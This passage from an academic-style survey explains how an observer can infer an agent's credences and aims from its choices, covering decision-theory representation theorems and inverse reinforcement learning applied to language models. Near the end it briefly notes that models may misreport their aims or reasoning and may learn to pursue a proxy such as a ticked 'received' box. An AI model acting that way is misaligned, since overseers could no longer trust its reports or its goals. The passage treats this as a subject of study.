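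Bernheim and Rangel reply that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whether or not they reflect an underlying preference. This may satisfy a planner who wants to defer to people's decisions, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to know what an AI system is trying to achieve. Manzini and Mariotti's objection is right for that purpose, since an unbroken pattern of choices is only evidence of a preference. The objection matters less for prediction, because the observer can check the retained comparisons on new menus. If the agent overlooks bicycles whenever it sees a van, the forecast that it will take the van can be correct even though the explanation that it prefers the van is wrong. The forecast will fail once something draws the agent's attention to the bicycle.

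## Representation theorems that demand less coherence

Savage's theorem does not apply to an agent with a single preference cycle, even if the cycle is among brands of packing tape and the observer only wants to know how likely the agent thinks rain is. Some later theorems avoid this problem by requiring coherence only in a small set of simple bets, and others by replacing expected utility with a rule that allows particular violations of Savage's axioms.

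### Bets with two outcomes

Elliott's theorem for frequently irrational agents uses only gambles with two outcomes, one if some proposition is true and the other if it is false. It places no conditions on how the agent chooses between more complicated options.

The agent must also believe that each outcome implies the condition under which it gets that outcome. The outcomes of a bet on rain are therefore not "a battery charge" and "no charge" but "a charge on a rainy day" and "no charge on a dry day". The value of the bet is

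U(bet) = Cr(rain) × U(charge on a rainy day) + Cr(dry) × U(no charge on a dry day).

Because the weather is part of each outcome, a charge can be worth more to the agent in one kind of weather than in the other. Savage's theorem had to assume that this never happens. But the observer must now know how the agent ranks a charge on a rainy day against a charge on a dry day, and can't find out by offering that choice, because no agent can choose the weather. Elliott regards preferences as mental states for which choices are only evidence, so the observer may use other evidence too. For a language model, that evidence would probably be the preference it states when asked.

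The observer first looks for a proposition to which the agent gives a credence of one half, such as a coin landing heads. Ramsey's test for this is whether the agent is indifferent to swapping the bet's outcomes for heads and tails. Each outcome needs a version with heads and a version with tails that the agent values equally. This condition is weaker than Ramsey's requirement that the agent never care about the proposition in itself, because the agent may still care about the coin in other situations.

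Bets on the coin then measure utilities. An agent that gives heads and tails equal credence prefers "A if heads, D if tails" to "B if heads, C if tails" exactly when

U(A) − U(B) > U(C) − U(D).

Enough of these comparisons fix the utilities, apart from the zero and unit. The observer can then rearrange the formula for the value of a bet to find any other credence:

Cr(P) = (U(bet on P) − U(worse outcome)) / (U(better outcome) − U(worse outcome)).

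Suppose the better outcome has utility 90 and the worse one 10. If a bet on rain has utility 70, the agent's credence in rain is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.75. If a bet on "rain or snow", with the same utilities for its outcomes, has utility 30, the agent's credence in "rain or snow" is (30 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.25. These credences cannot be probabilities, because rain cannot be more probable than "rain or snow", but Elliott constructs an example in which an agent has both credences and satisfies all the axioms. The agent may also give a contradiction some credence. The axioms connect a proposition only with its negation and with propositions that the agent believes to be equivalent to it.

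An agent's credences in a proposition and its negation must still add up to 1, because a bet that wins in rain is the same gamble as one that loses in dry weather. This excludes the agent whose bets implied 0.3 for rain and 0.6 for dry weather. Elliott thinks the least plausible axiom is the one that requires all bets on a proposition to imply the same credence, and shows that without it the observer gets a range, which only limits what the agent's credence is likely to be. If bets on rain imply a credence in rain of 0.3 and bets on dry weather imply a credence in rain of 0.4, the range is 0.3 to 0.4. The agent may have a precise credence in this range and value its bets inconsistently, or it may have no precise credence.

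The theorem measures how strongly the agent believes each proposition on a list, but the observer must already know enough about the agent's mind to supply the list and to say which implications the agent believes. Elliott suggests partly checking these implications by testing whether the agent is indifferent between P and "P and Q", as it should be if it believes P implies Q. Preferences among simple gambles must also be transitive, and they must be complete unless the observer settles for ranges of utilities.

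The agent must also be neutral to risk, valuing a bet at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by its credences. If it has a credence of 0.75 in rain but cautiously treats this as 0.7 when it bets, the observer will infer a credence of 0.7. Elliott expects people to come close to maximising expected utility in simple gambles, but less so as their options become more complicated. Allais's pattern cannot arise among these gambles, because one of his lotteries has three outcomes. That removes a well-known counterexample, but it doesn't show that people or language models satisfy the remaining axioms.

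### Credences without utilities

In a 1998 study by Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete, most people chose a lottery that was stochastically dominated by the alternative. The lottery they chose gave a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96. The alternative gave a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. It dominates because it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount, and a better chance of reaching $14 or $96. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) uses this result to argue against theorems that assign credences only to agents that maximise expected utility. People who choose the dominated lottery presumably still have beliefs about other things, such as whether it will rain.

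Neth's axioms concern only bets that pay a better prize if some event happens and a worse prize otherwise:

- The agent's ranking of bets with the same two prizes is complete and transitive.
- Which of two events it would rather bet on does not depend on the prizes.
- It prefers at least one outcome to another.
- It ranks the better prize for certain at least as high as any bet, and any bet at least as high as the worse prize for certain.
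- Adding the same non-overlapping event to two bets does not change their order.
- The states divide finely enough, as in Savage's sixth axiom.

If an agent satisfies these axioms, exactly one probability distribution matches its ranking of events. The observer finds it with the numbered balls, as in Savage's theory. The fourth and fifth axioms replace the sure-thing principle, which Savage applied to all acts. Outside these bets, the agent may show Allais's pattern, choose dominated lotteries, fail to compare most options or have preference cycles. An observer could therefore measure a language model's credence in rain even if the model ranked three charities in a cycle.

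Unlike Elliott's theorem, Neth's yields no utilities. It works for an agent that distinguishes only a good outcome from a bad one, but the agent's credences must be coherent. Ellsberg's pattern breaks the fifth axiom, and someone who enjoys gambling enough to prefer a bet to its prize breaks the fourth. Neth proves that no probability distribution can match an agent's ranking of events unless the first five axioms hold, so none can match these agents' rankings. The theorem also requires infinitely many states.

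It also does not solve the problem of prizes that are worth more in some states than in others. The earlier agent, which had a credence of 0.8 in rain but valued everything four times as much on dry days, satisfies all six axioms, and the observer still infers a credence of 0.5.

Credences measured this way can show that some of an agent's other choices are bad. Suppose Ann would rather bet on drawing a red marble than a black one. She must then choose between two tickets. The first pays $1 for red and $2 for yellow, and the second pays $1 for black and $2 for yellow. The axioms allow her to prefer the second ticket, but she thinks red is more probable than black and she likes money, so the first is better by her own standards. An observer who had defined her beliefs by her choice of ticket could not have criticised that choice.

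### When an agent distorts probabilities

Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, keeps a single utility function but changes how the agent weights outcomes. It transforms probabilities with a function w, where w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. An outcome's weight is w applied to the probability of doing at least that well, minus w applied to the probability of doing better. If w(p) = p for every p, the rule is expected utility.

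In the Allais choices, lottery 1 gives $2,500 with probability 0.33, $2,400 with probability 0.66 and nothing otherwise, and lottery 2 gives $2,400 for certain. Let the utilities be 1 for $2,500, 0.96 for $2,400 and 0 for nothing. Lottery 1 has an expected utility of 0.9636, so an expected-utility maximiser chooses it over lottery 2, which has 0.96. Now suppose that w leaves 0.33 and 0.34 unchanged but w(0.99) is 0.95. Lottery 1 is then worth only

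0.33 × 1 + (0.95 − 0.33) × 0.96 = 0.925,

and the agent chooses lottery 2. It still prefers lottery 3, a 0.33 chance of $2,500, to lottery 4, a 0.34 chance of $2,400, because 0.33 is more than 0.34 × 0.96. The 1% chance of winning nothing has a weight of 0.05 in lottery 1, where it is all that stands between the agent and a certain prize.

The rule uses ranks because weighting each probability separately can lead an agent to choose dominated lotteries. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky revised their prospect theory partly for this reason, according to *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025).

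Distorted probability weights bias the usual measurement of utility. Suppose a lost parcel has utility 0 and a punctual one has utility 1. If an agent is indifferent between a late parcel and a lottery with a 70% chance of a punctual parcel and a 30% chance of a lost one, the late parcel's utility is w(0.7), which might be 0.6 rather than the 0.7 that the usual method gives. In 1996 Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published the trade-off method, which avoids this problem by keeping the chances fixed and varying only the prizes. Suppose a coin decides the prize and an agent is indifferent between the two options in each row.

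| First option | Second option |
|---|---|
| $100 if heads, $25 if tails | $169 if heads, $9 if tails |
| $169 if heads, $25 if tails | $256 if heads, $9 if tails |

Heads always pays more than tails, so it has the same weight h in all four options, and tails has the weight 1 − h. The two rows then give

h × (u($169) − u($100)) = (1 − h) × (u($25) − u($9)),

h × (u($256) − u($169)) = (1 − h) × (u($25) − u($9)).

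The right-hand sides are equal, so $169 lies halfway in utility between $100 and $256. The observer can work this out without finding h. More rows of the same kind would extend the scale upwards in equal steps of utility.

The agent in this example has a utility equal to the square root of the prize and gives heads a weight of 0.4. Ramsey's and Elliott's methods would both mismeasure its utilities. The agent doesn't care whether the larger prize comes with heads or tails, so the observer would give heads a weight of 0.5. The observer would then find that the agent values "$256 if heads, $100 if tails" the same as a sure $154 or so, and would take that amount as the halfway point in utility between $100 and $256, which is about $15 too low.

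The trade-off method also works if the prize depends on rain and the observer doesn't know the agent's credence in rain. But each question starts from the previous answer, so an error in the first step affects every later one. With a language model whose choices vary, the observer would need many repetitions to locate each point of indifference.

Once the observer knows the agent's utilities, they can work out the weight it gives to rain from how much it values a bet on rain. But a weight of 0.4 could come from a credence of 0.4 that w leaves unchanged or from a credence of 0.5 that w reduces. Neth's bets can distinguish these cases by comparing the bet on rain with a bet, for the same prize, on drawing one of 50 specified balls from 100 equally likely ones. Since w affects both bets in the same way, an agent that is indifferent between them has a credence of 0.5 in rain, whatever w is.

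### When an agent assumes the worst

This comparison fails for an agent that shows Ellsberg's pattern, because no single set of credences fits its bets. For such agents, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. This rule values each act by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions. In Ellsberg's urn, red has a probability of 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3. If the prize has utility 1, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, since there may be no black balls. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3, but a bet on "red or yellow" is worth only 1/3, since there may be no yellow balls. The agent therefore prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which is Ellsberg's pattern.

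A more flexible version gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α. It can describe agents that are only mildly cautious, but it makes their beliefs harder to identify. Dembo and colleagues give an example that fits Ellsberg's urn. An agent holds a ticket with a prize for each colour, and weights the utility of the red prize by 1/3, the worse of the other two by 1/2 and the better by 1/6. The agent may think black has a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3 and have an α of 3/4. Or it may think the probability lies between 1/6 and 1/2 and consider only the worst case. Every such ticket has the same value under both descriptions, so an observer can't tell from the agent's choices how much it thinks it knows about the urn.

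### How much the looser rules explain

Andrews suggests worst-case rules as an alternative standard for language models and points to a method that Polisson, Quah and Renou developed for testing such rules on a finite record of choices. The evidence so far comes from people. In the experiment behind *Ever Since Allais*, 168 students each divided a budget among three tickets 50 times, at different prices. Each ticket paid off in one of three equally likely states. Dembo and colleagues calculated Afriat's efficiency index for each student under three increasingly strict standards.

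| What a utility function must satisfy | Students scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| It increases with every ticket | 63.1% |
| It also ranks dominating combinations higher | 28.0% |
| It has the expected utility form | 16.1% |

A student breaks the second standard by buying more of a more expensive ticket than of a cheaper one, because swapping the quantities would give the same chances for less money. Rank-dependent utility respects dominance, so it can fit no more students than the second row shows. Replacing expected utility with any rule that respects dominance raises the share of students scoring above 0.95 from 16.1% to at most 28.0%. For 85.1% of the students, the gap between a perfect score and the second score was larger than the gap between the second and the third. The looser rules were designed to explain violations of independence, which were the smaller problem for most of these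 students. But one careless purchase can lower the score of someone who otherwise follows a rule closely.

Looser rules helped more in *Ever since Ellsberg*, where Dembo and colleagues analysed the choices of 154 people who knew the probability of only one of three states. Expected utility with equal probabilities gave 28.6% of them a fit score above 0.9. Using whichever of two alternatives fitted each person better raised that share to 50.0%. One alternative was a weighted average of the worst and best cases, and the other was any rule that respects dominance and treats the three states as equally likely. The share could not exceed 68.2% under any rule that respects dominance given the known probabilities and treats the two uncertain states alike. The weighted average fitted better for 42.9% of people and the other alternative for 44.8%, so an observer who assumed one rule for everybody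 would misdescribe a large minority. The best-fitting weight on the worst case, α, was usually just above one half, which implies only mild caution.

### Numbers for pairs instead of options

None of these rules can describe a preference cycle, because each gives every option a single value. Peter Fishburn's 1982 theory instead assigns a number to each pair of options. This number, φ(A, B), is the strength of the preference for A over B. It is positive if the agent prefers A and negative if the agent prefers B, and φ(B, A) = −φ(A, B). To compare two lotteries, the observer averages φ over every pair of outcomes, one from each lottery, weighted by their probabilities. If φ(A, B) equals u(A) − u(B) for every pair, the theory reduces to expected utility.

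Suppose the pair values are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A, the same as the agent's log-odds in the Bradley-Terry example. Pair values preserve the cycle that the fitted utilities lost in that example, and the observer can measure them with lotteries. This agent is indifferent between A and a lottery that yields B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 5/7, because 2/7 × 1 − 5/7 × 0.4 = 0. From this indifference, the observer can infer that the preference for C over A is 0.4 times as strong as the preference for A over B.

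Each option loses to another, but a lottery that yields A with probability 5/12, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 5/12 does not lose to anything.

| Compared with | Strength of the preference for the lottery |
|---|---|
| A | 1/6 × (−1) + 5/12 × 0.4 = 0 |
| B | 5/12 × 1 + 5/12 × (−1) = 0 |
| C | 5/12 × (−0.4) + 1/6 × 1 = 0 |

The agent is indifferent between this lottery and each of the three options, and therefore between it and any other lottery over them. Each option's probability is proportional to the pair value between the other two. B gets the least because the preference between C and A is the weakest. Every finite set of options has at least one unbeaten lottery. Someone who wants to give the agent what it prefers most can therefore offer this lottery, but that works only until the draw, after which the agent holds one of the three options and prefers another.

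Fishburn's theory allows cycles of three or more options but still requires a definite preference within each pair. Dembo and colleagues could test this because their budgets had three tickets. With only two goods, every conflict includes two purchases that directly contradict each other, but with three goods a longer cycle can occur without one. Purchases conflicted for 83.9% of students, and all of these students made at least one pair of purchases that directly contradicted each other. Dembo and colleagues conclude that theories like Fishburn's cannot explain these students' choices. The theory might fit a language model better if the model answered each pair the same way every time, whichever option came first, and its answers still formed a cycle.

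Estimating pair values takes far more data than estimating utilities, because an observer who knows how an agent compares A with B and B with C still can't infer how it compares A with C. The theory still makes predictions about lotteries, but for choices between guaranteed outcomes it only restates the choices already observed.

### What the observer loses

A decision rule that permits more behaviour also allows more explanations of the same choices. The Allais choices contradict expected utility but are consistent with rank-dependent utility. They fit a utility of 0.96 for $2,400 and a probability weight w(0.99) of 0.95 as well as they fit a utility of 0.5 and a w(0.99) of 0.6. Under rank-dependent utility, the choices therefore do little to constrain the agent's utilities.

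Polisson and colleagues compare expected utility, rank-dependent utility and looser rules by their predictive success as well as by how many people's choices they fit. Predictive success is the share of people whose choices fit a rule minus the share of randomly generated choice records that fit it. A rule that fitted 90% of people and 80% of random records would score 0.1, while a rule that fitted 50% of people and 5% of random records would score 0.45.

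The rules can also imply different beliefs. Suppose the observer knows that a battery charge has utility 1 and no charge has utility 0, in any weather. The agent values a bet on rain and a bet on dry weather at 0.4 each.

| Theory | What the observer infers about rain |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | Nothing, because 0.4 and 0.4 do not add up to 1 |
| Elliott's theorem without the consistency axiom | A credence that probably lies between 0.4 and 0.6 |
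| Rank-dependent utility | A credence of 0.5, with w(0.5) = 0.4 |
| Worst case only | A set of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Worst case with weight 0.6, best case with 0.4 | A set of probabilities from 0 to 1 |

A bet on 50 of the 100 numbered balls helps to choose between these. If the agent values that bet at 0.4 too, it undervalues even chances in general, as rank-dependent utility allows, and its credence in rain is 0.5. If it values the bet at 0.5, it accepts known chances as they are and is cautious only about bets on the weather, which supports one of the last two rows. More bets on the weather cannot distinguish those two rows, because an agent that is fairly sure rain is about as likely as not bets exactly like one that has no idea how likely rain is. To tell them apart, the observer needs evidence about belief that does not come from betting. Elliott's *The Measurement of Subjective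 Probability* surveys approaches that measure beliefs by their relations to one another instead of by their effects on choice.

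## Separating mistakes from preferences

The agent described earlier accepts a courier when told that it "delivers 95% of parcels" but rejects the same courier when told that it "loses 5%". An observer can still attribute a coherent utility function to the agent by treating one of these choices as a mistake. Perhaps the agent wants parcels to arrive and would accept the courier both times if it thought clearly, but is put off by the word "loses". Or it may have good reason to reject a courier that loses one parcel in twenty, and was misled by the word "delivers".

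Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, try to infer an agent's aims from what it does. They describe the aims with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the behaviour with a policy, which specifies what the agent does in each situation. Most of their methods assume that the agent picks the action with the best long-run reward, apart from random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the way of choosing as unknown too. They call it a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward together explain the agent's behaviour if

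planner(reward) = observed policy.

### Many ways to split the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward it is given and always produce the observed policy. The table shows five ways to split the two courier choices. Rejecting a courier always has a reward of 0.

| Reward for accepting "delivers 95%" | Reward for accepting "loses 5%" | Planner |
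|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Picks the higher reward, but rejects any courier described by its losses |
| −1 | −1 | Picks the higher reward, but accepts any courier described by its deliveries |
| 1 | −1 | Always picks the higher reward |
| −1 | 1 | Always picks the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | Accepts "delivers" and rejects "loses", whatever the reward |

Most people would favour one of the first two rows. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three degenerate: a perfect planner with a reward made to fit the behaviour, a perfectly perverse planner with the opposite reward, and a planner that simply executes the behaviour.

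More observations would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Changing the environment can reduce some of the ambiguity about a coherent agent's utilities, but here the observer can always extend each degenerate split to cover the new choices.

The ambiguity matters to any helper acting on the agent's behalf, because the helper may fall short of the best possible result for the agent's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, this shortfall is at least half the largest possible for some reward that fits the agent's behaviour.

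They wrote about inferring human preferences so that AI systems could learn what people want. But the formal result doesn't rely on any facts about people, so it applies to any agent with a policy, including a language model.

### Why the simplest split may be the wrong one

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward.

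Suppose the shortest program for an agent's behaviour has 1,000 characters, and a basic instruction, such as "apply this planner to this reward" or "ignore the reward", takes 20. Adding one such instruction to any split that fits the behaviour gives a program for that behaviour, so the split must have at least 980 characters. The planner that just executes the behaviour needs the original 1,000 characters plus one instruction, or 1,020. So no other split, including the intended one, can be more than 40 characters shorter. Similar reasoning applies to the perfect and perverse planners.

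An observer also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its opposite. If an agent wants parcels to arrive and has some bias, the observer can negate both the reward and the planner. This describes an agent that wants parcels to get lost but is bad at losing them. The two agents behave identically, and the second one's program is only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the intended split is more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation, and behaviour alone doesn't determine which choices are mistakes. People disagree about that too. In a study of Allais's choices that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, participants differed over which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

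This last step depends on facts about people and may fail for some AI systems. For a chess program that searches for winning moves, the intended split is much shorter than a list of its moves in every position. But the degenerate splits can contain the same program, so they are also short. The split in which the program wants to lose but chooses moves that work against that goal is short too, so simplicity doesn't favour the intended split over the others.

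The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended split takes a single character to write, so Armstrong and Mindermann require a "reasonable" language, in which the basic instructions are short. They find that other measures of simplicity, such as one that counts running time, don't rule out degenerate splits either.

### Alice's poker hand

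A similar ambiguity can arise with motives more ordinary than those of an agent that wants parcels lost and fails to lose them. In a case that Armstrong credits to Xavier O'Rourke, Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. That is improbable, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice can call (match his bet and compare hands) or fold.

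| | Alice thinks her hand is better | Alice thinks Bob's hand is better |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to win money | Call | Fold |
| She wants Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him | Fold | Call |

Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob and trust her reading of his manner. We can infer from her call that she has one of these combinations of desire and belief, but not which one.

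According to *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, a poker player's other choices may not reveal her preferences. If she played hard for money earlier, she may have done so because she thought her opponent, Bob, would enjoy beating a strong player. Letting her raise the bet would give the observer more evidence, but it would also allow more theories about how she expects Bob to respond.

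The ambiguity in Alice's case is easier to resolve than the ambiguity in the theorem, because both explanations assume that she chooses sensibly. An observer who knew her beliefs could therefore work out what she wants. If she had seen Bob's cards and knew that hers were better, a call would show that she wanted the money. Under the theorem, even that call would leave her aims uncertain, because she might be acting against them.

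### Assuming particular mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that observing behaviour cannot supply. One way to add them is to list the mistakes an agent might make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for impatience and false beliefs.

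Hyperbolic discounting models impatience by dividing the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, where k is larger for more impatient agents. If k is 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.23 and $110 in 31 days about 3.44, so the agent prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, it takes the $100 instead.

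Their agents walk around a small town looking for lunch. One sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. Another foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café. The longer route also passes a noodle shop, so a false belief can explain it too. The agent may have wanted noodles, wrongly believed the shop was open, and settled for the café after finding it closed.

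To infer preferences, the observer lists possible agents and gives each a prior probability. The observer then multiplies each prior by the probability that such an agent would have acted as observed, and divides by the sum of these products over all the agents. Suppose an agent eats doughnuts on two days and takes the long route to the café on a third, and the observer considers only two explanations.

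| | Prefers the café but is tempted by doughnuts | Prefers doughnuts and sometimes errs at random |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of doughnuts on the first day | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Probability of doughnuts on the second day | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the long route to the café | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.0405 |
| Probability after the three days | 0.69 | 0.31 |

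The agent probably prefers the café, even though it usually eats doughnuts, because an agent that preferred doughnuts would have little reason to take the long way round. In a similar case with a much larger set of possible agents, Evans and colleagues' method gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. When they showed 50 people the same three episodes, 54% concluded that it preferred the café. A method that allowed only for random error gave the opposite result, that the agent preferred doughnuts.

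The answer depends on the priors. If the observer starts with a probability of 0.2 for the tempted agent, the final figure is 0.36 instead of 0.69. The answer also depends on which agents the observer considers. Suppose the observer adds one with the tempted agent's utilities reversed and a planner that undoes the reversal. Both agents give every episode the same probability, so no number of lunches can change the odds between them. Evans and colleagues get a useful answer partly because they leave such agents out.

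The results agreed with people's judgements, which suggests that the method relies on the same normative assumptions that people make. These assumptions are reasonable for a person choosing lunch, since everyone knows what temptation is like. An observer of language models needs a different list of mistakes. Researchers who correct for a model's position bias already treat that bias as a mistake, because they assume the model doesn't value the first position for its own sake.

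Developers face a related problem when they train chatbots on people's ratings, because the ratings contain biases too. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets a rater's assumed level of rationality depend on which answers are being compared, instead of using one level for every comparison.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No list of mistakes will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the assumed planner distorts the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this depends on the kind of error. If the observer is wrong only about how noisy the agent's choices are, the error just rescales the inferred reward, as with fitted utilities. But a wrong guess about how much the agent discounts the future, or about what its actions do, can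 make the inferred reward badly wrong.

Suppose a delivery agent has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that it multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay. Driving straight to the customer has a reward of 1. Going through a depot has a reward of 0 on the first leg and 1 on the second, so that route is worth 0.9 and the agent drives straight there. An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.89 might infer that the first leg has a reward of −88.1 and the second a reward of 100. To the observer, the depot route is still worth −88.1 + 0.89 × 100 = 0.9, so the inferred reward fits the agent's choice. With the correct discount factor, the depot route is worth −88.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 1.9, so the inferred reward wrongly ranks it above driving straight there.

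The same thing happens if the observer is wrong about the effects of actions. Suppose a robot that tries to go right on a slippery floor is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. If every movement gives a reward of 1, the average reward is 1. The average is also 1 if moving straight gives −1 and each diagonal gives 2. These two reward functions are equivalent on the slippery floor, but on a dry floor, where the robot always moves straight, going right gives 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

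Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies in the same order) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders). Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the observer assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward will be less than 0.5 from the true one. The same holds for any mistake about the effects of actions.

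These are worst cases. An observer who assumed that the first leg to the depot had no reward would infer a reward of about 1.01 for the second, which is almost correct. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the observer would have to be sure that the true reward was among those left. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong assumptions about the planner can cause large errors but better assumptions reduce them. Realistic assumptions are therefore worth making, even though they guarantee little.

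*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. It assumes that the agent's behaviour exactly fits some reward close to its true one. Under that assumption, the inferred reward transfers to new environments about as well as the agent's own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because Skalse and Abate had shown that the standard methods tolerate an error in the planner only if it has the same effect as a small change in the reward. Someone slightly confused about a task may meet this condition, but an agent with strong temptations or false beliefs may not.

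### Evidence beyond choices

An observer of an AI system has other evidence, beginning with what the system was told. If Bob laid his cards face up, Alice's beliefs about them would no longer be in doubt, and a prompt can similarly help establish what a language model believes. Suppose a medical agent reads that a patient has a 90% chance of an infection and still withholds treatment. If it accepts the figure, the observer can rule out that it thought the patient was healthy. But it may not accept the figure, because it takes the case for fiction or a test, or trusts its training over the prompt. Prompts also contain instructions, so a choice may reflect the user's request more than any aim the model would otherwise pursue.

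A system's statements about its aims could help to separate a reward from its opposite, which choices alone can't do. If the agent says that it wants parcels delivered and that the word "loses" misled it, that supports the first row of the courier table. But speaking is also behaviour, so the observer must make assumptions about how the agent produces its answers. Alice has reasons to hide both her interest in Bob and the way she reads a poker hand. A language model might mislead without any such motive, because training rewarded a certain kind of answer or because the model can't detect what drives its choices. Yamin and colleagues' medical tests showed that models' decisions can reflect information that is missing from the probabilities they report.

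A system's internal workings could show how it reaches a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine two programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both may call in the same hand, but anyone who reads the code can see which program plays to win. Inspection might also reveal whether a system compares outcomes at all or, like the planner with no reward, just matches actions to situations. But these conclusions depend on knowing what the variables represent. A variable named "chance of winning" might stand for something else, and the numbers inside a neural network have no names, so researchers have to infer their meaning from what they correlate with. Even then, a pattern that correlates with utility may not affect the choice.

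Training records show what the developers rewarded. If they rewarded an agent for delivering parcels, it seems far-fetched that the agent wants parcels lost but consistently chooses actions that work against that aim. But such an agent would have earned just as much reward in training, so this judgement assumes that training rarely produces that combination of aim and planning. A more likely problem is that the agent learned to pursue something that accompanied the reward, such as getting customers to tick a box marked "received". Watching the agent while it learns may reveal little more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers agents whose average shortfall from the best possible result shrinks to zero as they learn. In general, an observer can infer only which action such an agent prefers in each situation, not how it ranks the others. The observer can estimate the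 reward under stronger assumptions about how the agent learns, with an error that depends on how often the agent visits each situation.

### Whether there is a coherent agent underneath

All of this assumes that the agent has coherent preferences beneath its mistakes. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who make this assumption about people. These economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen after reasoning correctly. Infante and colleagues think this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nothing in psychology supports this view.

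In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Students who had already received the mug, and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which figure is the mistake, or that either group had a correct value in mind.

Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. They give Joe unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control, and call the result SuperReasoner. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But that knowledge may not determine which is better overall, and if it doesn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent. If rationality required a fixed preference, he could invent one, but Joe would not have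 had it all along.

The objection may be even stronger for language models. If their answers come from a mixture of rankings, as Goldstein argues, there may be no single ranking that training or wording has distorted. Developers train models towards particular aims, so models may have coherent preferences in some areas, but the observer needs evidence of them.

One reply is that purified preferences don't require an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* distinguishes procedural from structural rationality and bases purification on the structural kind, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. On this view, the observer looks for a coherent set of preferences that the person's attitudes support, without supposing that some hidden part of the person already reasons from it. This avoids positing a trapped agent, but Joe's attitudes may support a preference for cake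 just as well as one for fruit.

Another reply is that the observer's account need only predict well. Infante and colleagues accept this for descriptive theories. They also allow a doctor to adjust a patient's inconsistent answers to fit a decision model, as long as nobody claims to have discovered the patient's true preferences. Such prediction can be very useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16–24%. This did not require establishing whether drivers have coherent underlying preferences.

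This reply is convincing for familiar situations, where all five explanations of the courier choices predict the same behaviour and the observer can use any of them. Their predictions differ once the planner changes. Suppose developers train the agent to ignore wording. The agent should now accept the courier both times if it wanted parcels delivered and the word "loses" misled it, but reject the courier both times if the word "delivers" misled it. The developers can run this test, but to infer the original preference from the result, they have to assume that the training corrected the planner without changing the reward.
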